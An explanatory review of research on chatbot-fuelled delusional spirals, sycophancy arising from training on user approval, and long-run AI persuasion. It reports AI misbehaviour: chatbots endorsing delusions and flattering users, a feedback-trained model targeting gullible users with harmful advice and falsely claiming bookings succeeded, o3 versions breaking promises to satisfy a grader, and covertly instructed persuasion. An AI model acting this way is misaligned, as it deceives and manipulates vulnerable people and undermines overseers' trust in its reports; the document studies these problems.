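*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether researchers are testing the product that people use. Most tests reach a model through its API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses an app or website that may add its own instructions and filters. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the public interface. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or had a pseudoscientific idea. Two research assistants graded every reply.

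On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, after the graders weighted each instance by severity. Harmful behaviour included praising the user, escalating the story and treating a delusion as true. ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A score from one channel in one month is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

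*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on real conversations, using 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Newer models replied to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies. Each reply was based on the original transcript up to that point, so a model's replies never affected the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, and how often they expressed a personal bond with the user.

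| Source of replies | Delusional content | Personal bond |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% | 7% |

The drop in the rate of delusional content from 86% in the original replies to 16% for GPT-5.4 overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbots behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50%. The drop from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of the improvement, and it is still large.

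Newer or larger models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64% of replies, compared with 56% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with a low rate of delusional content could still respond poorly in a crisis. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B produced such content in 13% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the replies tested for this, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

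Longer conversations made the results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%. An extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The main test used excerpts of no more than 20 messages, so its figures probably understate the problem in conversations as long as Brooks's.

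However, the newer models had to continue conversations that older chatbots had already led astray. The test measures recovery, and a model that recovers badly might still have prevented the spiral if it had written the early replies. Researchers would have to test newer models in whole conversations to find out. *DelusionEval* also tested the models through their APIs, so the differences Kirgis and colleagues found may apply here too.

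### How common spirals are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common these spirals are. The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI, which reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this would be roughly 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time, but the figure doesn't measure how many had delusions connected with the chatbot. Some users would show these signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, because people with psychotic illnesses use it too. The figure could also miss people like Brooks, whose early messages might have passed for enthusiasm about mathematics.

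Collections of cases describe what happens in spirals but can't show how common they are. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. The researchers identified delusions in 102 of them, and the most common theme was again that the AI was conscious (46%). About a third of all the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, and 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. People who volunteer such reports are unlikely to be typical of those affected, and relatives may not know a person's full medical history.

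### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists began calling these cases "AI psychosis" in 2025, but it is not a recognised diagnosis. Several psychiatrists object that most reports describe delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that also characterise psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* uses "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical cases, to avoid implying that the chatbot caused them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than an illness.

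Clinicians disagree even about Brooks's case. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She noted that he was sleeping and eating too little and using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had used cannabis for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

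The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks repeatedly looked for such evidence, and he gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. From the published account, it seems more accurate to call him misled by ChatGPT than psychotic, though a reader of the transcript can't diagnose him.

Mehta and colleagues set out a rival view, that technology shapes the content of delusions without causing them. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, someone who now believes that a chatbot is conscious might have believed in an earlier decade that the television was sending them messages. Clinicians also often find that contradicting a delusion doesn't work, so a chatbot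 that agrees with a delusion may do no more harm than one that argues against it.

This explanation is most plausible for people who were already ill. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder who reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, though later ones urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. He might have become delusional without ChatGPT, but its replies could still have affected what he did.

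The rival view can't be ruled out just because few of the 185 reports mention earlier psychosis. Nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and some of these people might have had one anyway. Brooks's case is better evidence against that view. ChatGPT not only gave him a subject but also supplied false test results, explained away the silence of experts and answered his doubts for three weeks. Radio and television can't respond to what a particular person has just said.

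A chatbot might also make a delusion worse without having caused it. Mehta and colleagues note that many people hold somewhat delusional ideas, and that these become clinically serious when people think about them more, believe them more strongly and are more distressed by them. A chatbot that is always available to discuss an idea could increase both the attention a person gives it and their belief in it. This seems the most plausible explanation for many of the cases, but it needs evidence from people whose conversations did not go wrong.

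Companies could randomly assign extra protections to gather some of that evidence without exposing anyone to greater risk. In August 2025 OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and Adler has suggested encouraging users to start new chats. A company could introduce such a measure for a random half of its users first and check whether signs of delusion became less common in that half. A clear difference would be evidence that long conversations contribute to delusions, and the company could then extend the protection to everyone.

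## How user approval shapes the next model

The chatbots in these spirals probably agreed so readily partly because of how developers had trained them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so a slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency to agree in the model.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

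In an invented example, a user writes that a four-day week always raises productivity, which is false. Raters compare two replies, one that agrees with her and one that corrects her, and 55% of them choose the one that agrees. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual version, the scores have to fit

P(raters prefer agreement) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(agree) − *r*(correct))).

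A 55% preference therefore gives agreement a lead of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

In the last step, training makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β*r*).

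Here β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β). The table shows results for a model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training.

| Training pressure (β) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is 55% in every row. If the model had started out agreeing half the time, β = 1 would have brought its agreement rate to exactly 55%, and a higher β would have exaggerated the raters' preference.

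How often a model agrees after training depends partly on how often it agreed before. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 10, so a model that almost always gives the right answer is partly protected. The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose 55% of them prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth. The average lead is then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10, or about −0.11, and gentle training would make the model less agreeable even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

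To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They generated 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. Optimising for the same reward can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse.

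One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias and hold agreement at 20%, however strongly training optimized for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that the smallest penalty that achieves this keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. They haven't tested this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The developer also needs a reliable way to tell when a user is wrong. Without one, the model would lose reward for agreeing with users who are right as well.

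Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when users rate replies to their own messages, as they do with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. This prediction is still a conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update of GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

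A modest change in how the signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main signal favours correcting the user by 0.2 and thumbs ratings favour agreeing by 0.5. The combined signal favours correction by 0.06 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but agreement by 0.08 if it has 60%. At β = 10, a model that initially agreed with false claims 20% of the time would end up doing so 12% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

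The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

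The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so a model that had become better at winning approval would pass.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

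OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users liked the model. It also planned an optional trial phase and said it would announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

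This is the clearest case of user approval making a widely used chatbot worse, but the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The restored version also had the problem, since Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT began the following month. OpenAI's newer models have done better in tests such as *DelusionEval*. The new release tests may have helped, but too much else changed between the models to attribute the improvement to them.

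### Asking for ratings later

Some experimental evidence supports waiting to collect feedback until people know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customers. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise, their score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

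When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero. One assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In another version, customers rated the assistant after they had made their purchase and learned something about how it turned out. Satisfaction and scores then rose together, and the assistant said that none of the televisions was 8K. Liang and colleagues also report that human participants got better results from assistants trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

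Developers wouldn't have to wait for real outcomes, because a model can simulate them. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. It is less clear how well this would work for advice about a quarrel or a career. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but a simulator would have to guess how an apology would go.

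### Different answers for easily influenced users

Training on approval can also lead a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The original model had been through safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all test conversations. Within a few rounds of the new training, the model was encouraging users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence. In another test, a booking tool kept failing out of users' sight, and the model learned to tell them their trip was booked.

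The researchers then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from short user descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the researchers removed that hint, so the model can also use other differences between the groups. In a real product, a memory feature could supply such details.

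Ordinary tests missed the problem. On standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that misled 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The usual precautions were unreliable too:

- Mixing in safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

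A better release test would give a model the same request from users with different histories and compare the answers. Developers can also rely more on paid raters, because a model usually has no information about them and so can't single out those who are most easily influenced.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. It shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and companies combine thumbs ratings with other signals. The GPT-4o update five months later made the basic incentive look realistic, but OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and reported nothing about the model treating vulnerable users differently.

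### Siding with the grader

In much of today's training, an automated grader gives the approval, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training makes a model follow the grader even against the wishes of its users or developer. Such behavior is hard to see in normal use because a good grader rewards what the developer wants.

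Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in one training run, and trained two copies of each on large sets of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished at all costs. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

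| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points later. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, showed a similar pattern. The grader's influence also grew during training, on average, in 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Little changed when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, so the later versions weren't simply better at absorbing documents.

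These results come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, not the o3 that the public used. The versions came from a single run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of coding. The invented documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer than usual, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

It is unclear whether the same tendency would extend to human approval. If it did, it would weaken some remedies for sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting such a model may only teach it what the grader wants in a particular setting. A developer who penalised flattery might then get a model that avoided flattery only where it expected a penalty.

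### Words that spread from models to people

In a slower, cultural loop, people pick up habits from models, and developers later train new models on what those people write. Word choice is the easiest habit to trace, because early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" far more than people did. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites research suggesting that this overuse came from training on human feedback. If so, the loop began with the tastes of a fairly small group of raters.

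These words have also become more common in writing, but people may have pasted in ChatGPT's text, so unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted them. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models were becoming more common in machine-learning conference talks, but speakers may have written those talks with ChatGPT's help. Anderson and colleagues instead used 22 million words from conversational podcasts. After 2022, the use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while the use of their synonyms barely changed. Six of the 20 became less common, including "realm" and "crucial", and the researchers leave open whether AI caused the overall rise.

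A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), makes a stronger case that it did. Its data, since extended to April 2026, now cover 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for spontaneous speech. The researchers compared "delve" with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

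The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 noticed the pattern. Because the researchers randomly chose which synonym the chatbot used, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. People also pick up words from each other to a similar extent.

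"Delve" also shows that such a loop can correct itself. Use of the word peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. By then, many people saw the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it much less. An opinion that spread this way would be harder to spot than an odd word, so people might not correct it as quickly.

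People may also change what they teach a model once they know they are teaching it. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept a share of some money. Those who thought their choices would train an AI system were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though rejecting them cost money.

### Lock-in and the evidence from ChatGPT logs

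If views spread the way words do, a society might get stuck with a mistaken one. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that some beliefs become dominant and persist while the alternatives fade. They showed how this could happen using a mathematical model and a simulation, but neither involved real people.

The researchers analyzed about 838,000 real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They extracted the ideas that concerned morality, politics or religion. To measure the variety of these ideas, they arranged them in a tree of related concepts and calculated how far apart they typically were. Then they checked whether the slope of the trend in variety changed suddenly on the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. On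 the main measure, variety turned downward all three times.

Even if the new versions caused those bends, that wouldn't establish a loop. A new version has different abilities and a different style, so people may use it for different tasks. In a loop, the new version would have to learn a narrower range of ideas from people and pass it back to them, and these logs can't show what OpenAI trained its models on. People's messages are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may have the same views as before.

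Another possibility is that the new versions attracted different users. To check, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. They describe their evidence as preliminary, which seems right.

One proposed experiment would use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, which could show whether chatbots narrow the range of ideas that people write about. To test the rest of the loop, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on the writing of users who saw altered answers and one on the writing of users who didn't, and see whether any difference between the groups carried over to the models.

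The mathematical model also implies a possible remedy, which is to reduce the weight that the AI model or its users give to the other's views. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product of the three numbers is 1.44, which is above the threshold of 1. Halving either weight lowers the product to 0.72, and the group eventually finds the truth. Developers control one of the weights, since they decide how much a new model learns from its users' opinions. Nobody has yet shown that reducing it would work outside the mathematical model.

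## Does mutual influence raise the risk of long-run manipulation?

Lock-in could leave a society with a mistaken belief that nobody chose for it. A more alarming possibility is that years of talking to chatbots could gradually move large numbers of people towards beliefs and choices that somebody else prefers, while bypassing their judgement. The argument that this is a serious risk has five premises:

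1. Models can change what people believe and do.
2. People keep relying on models without finding out when they are wrong.
3. Small shifts add up over time.
4. Something gives the shifts a consistent direction, such as the aim of whoever operates the chatbot, an incentive in training or a goal of the model's own.
5. Ordinary correctives, such as friends, news and experience, don't cancel the shifts.

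### Persuasion and continued reliance

The first premise has the most evidence, since single conversations have moved opinions considerably in several experiments. The best objection is that researchers paid people to have those conversations and most of the effect faded within months.

There is also good evidence that people who get no feedback rely on a bad adviser as much as on a good one. Familiarity may strengthen that reliance. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had information about them. However, everyone talked to a model, so the study can't show how people would have answered the same daily questions without one.

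In many everyday tasks mistakes soon show, so the premise about reliance is most plausible for personal, moral and political questions.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of whether small shifts add up, a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

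| Group | People | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | A chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot |
| Open | 632 | An ordinary chatbot, then one conversation that openly argued against their view |

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add a sentence or two about it only when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs or taxes, and at most once per conversation. Most replies came from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, though users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

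Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments would shift a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

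The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, and it is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a test for movement in one direction. Even the top of that interval is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but someone in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the topic in the 24 hours before that survey. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

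### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade the covert group about basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits many everyday conversations. After five weeks the chatbot had raised it with only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

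Low exposure doesn't fully explain why covert persuasion had a smaller effect than open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received at least one covert argument was 0.068, still about a fifth of the open conversation's. They also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (1.87 against 0.78) but were no more persuaded.

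Basic income was probably an easier topic for persuasion, since few Americans have firm views on it. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot would have had even fewer chances to influence people on those topics. The direction of the argument may also have mattered. The covert effect was 0.057 among people the chatbot tried to win over to basic income and 0.022 among supporters it tried to turn against the policy. The second effect may have been smaller because the chatbot often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it.

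Dropout can't explain the result, because 81% of each group answered the final survey and those who did were similar across groups. Selection before the experiment is a bigger concern. The researchers emailed nearly 5 million voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled, and randomised only those who had been active. They also paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations, and had warned them in the consent form about possible persuasion. The payment probably increased exposure, while the warning may have made people more resistant.

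### Do the shifts add up?

Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing. But most participants saw no arguments in the first five weeks, so there was little to accumulate. The experiment is a much better test of whether a chatbot can persuade people covertly than of whether repeated persuasion builds up. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first result was so small.

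A pilot before the main experiment provides better evidence on whether effects accumulate. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health for a random half of participants, and to be balanced for the rest. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect in the main experiment. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

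That is roughly what would happen if 84% of the effect survived each week. Suppose a chatbot adds a shift of *s* every week, and a fraction *r* of the total survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks the total is

*s* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*),

which levels off at *s* / (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.84, the ceiling is about six times the weekly shift, and eight weeks are enough to get three-quarters of the way there. If the covert arguments about basic income had arrived evenly and faded at this rate, their effect would never have passed about 0.045, however long the experiment ran.

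This is a rough calculation, and the ceiling would disappear if part of each shift were permanent. A small part of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments was still there months later. If that remainder never faded, many conversations on the same subject could add up to a large change. A temporary shift can also have permanent consequences if someone acts on it, for example by ending a marriage.

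### Personal beliefs, companions and agreement

The basic income result is not a good guide to every kind of belief. A chatbot with a political message can deliver it only when the subject comes up, but a user who asks about her marriage every evening raises the subject herself. The social media pilot is closer to the marriage example because its topic was certain to come up, and its effect was much larger than the one for basic income. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

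Companion chatbots also differ from the experimental chatbot. Participants had used the experimental one for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, and they rated their trust in it at 3.4 out of 5, whereas some people talk to a companion for years and consider it a partner. The covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060) than among those who hadn't (0.021), as one would expect if companions had more influence, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

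The most important limitation is that the covert chatbot always disagreed with its user, whereas sycophantic models agree. People have less reason to resist an adviser that takes their side, and in the quarrel experiments they trusted it more. They may also be less likely to notice anything wrong. Velez and colleagues therefore provide little reassurance about agreement that strengthens a mistaken belief. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which prolonged exposure to sycophantic advice lowered people's satisfaction with human interaction. This is some evidence that such agreement can have longer-term effects, but it does not show that people's beliefs became steadily more distorted.

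### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Real conversations provide some evidence of how often agreement goes wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated that potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude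 had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). Conversations usually risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic agreement, and outright fabrication was rare. In the severe cases, Claude told users that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Most of these conversations escalated, with users seeking confirmation and building on it.

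These rates are rough. The ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, that standard treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that one false alarm in every 2,000 conversations would account for about two-thirds of them. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never returned to say so. The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound.

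Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but the researchers had often identified these cases by the user's regret.

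Users can lower their rating because of a harm only if they notice it, so approval is a particularly poor guide to whether a conversation has left someone with a false belief. Ratings also can't show what users would have thought of a more candid reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. The increase was sharpest around June 2025 and also appeared within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

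### Drift and steering

A false belief that grows because a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone is an example of undirected drift. Nobody chose the belief, and another user might have drifted the other way. In deliberate steering, somebody uses the chatbot to lead people to a particular conclusion.

Operators can try to steer users. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Advertising gives companies a more ordinary motive. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes AI companies racing to collect data on users' behaviour for advertising, and reports that some ChatGPT users already suspect its answers include paid placements.

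The best objection is that steering strong enough to work may drive users away. In the basic-income experiment, users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased, and they were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. Since the researchers were paying them to keep talking, the experiment can't show whether they would have left otherwise.

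Training on approval pushes a model towards whatever each user wants to hear, which is seldom the same conclusion for everyone. This push may be weak in some systems. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. They used one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the replies people will favour, to choose among up to 32 replies to each prompt. Choosing more selectively did not reduce disempowering answers or substantially increase them.

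The third possibility is that a model pursues a goal of its own. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this could be very dangerous. The persuasion experiments show that a model would be able to persuade people, but they don't show whether it would do so for its own goal, because the researchers either assigned the model a side or gave it none.

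Drift and steering affect public opinion differently. If a million people each move 5 points in a random direction, the average typically moves by only 5 / √1,000,000, or 0.005 points. If they all move the same way, it moves by 5. Sycophancy could instead widen the gap between groups. If half the population starts at 40 and half at 60, and every chatbot pushes its user 5 points away from 50, the average stays at 50 but the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

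Mutual influence therefore seems to raise the risk of drift more than the risk of steering. A chatbot that yields to each user is poorly suited to persuading them all of the same view. GPT-4o, for example, softened its assigned stance in debates. Agreement could still help an operator later, if it makes users trust the chatbot and that trust makes them more receptive to a message on another subject. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence.

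### Simon's objection

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention and then changing views they may hold deeply. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he adds that people are generally sceptical of political messages and discount information from sources they distrust. These are some of the obstacles to long-run manipulation. Simon also recalls the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a firm whose supposed power to sway voters with personalised advertising has not stood up to research.

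The 2026 American midterm elections fit this view. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters contacted.

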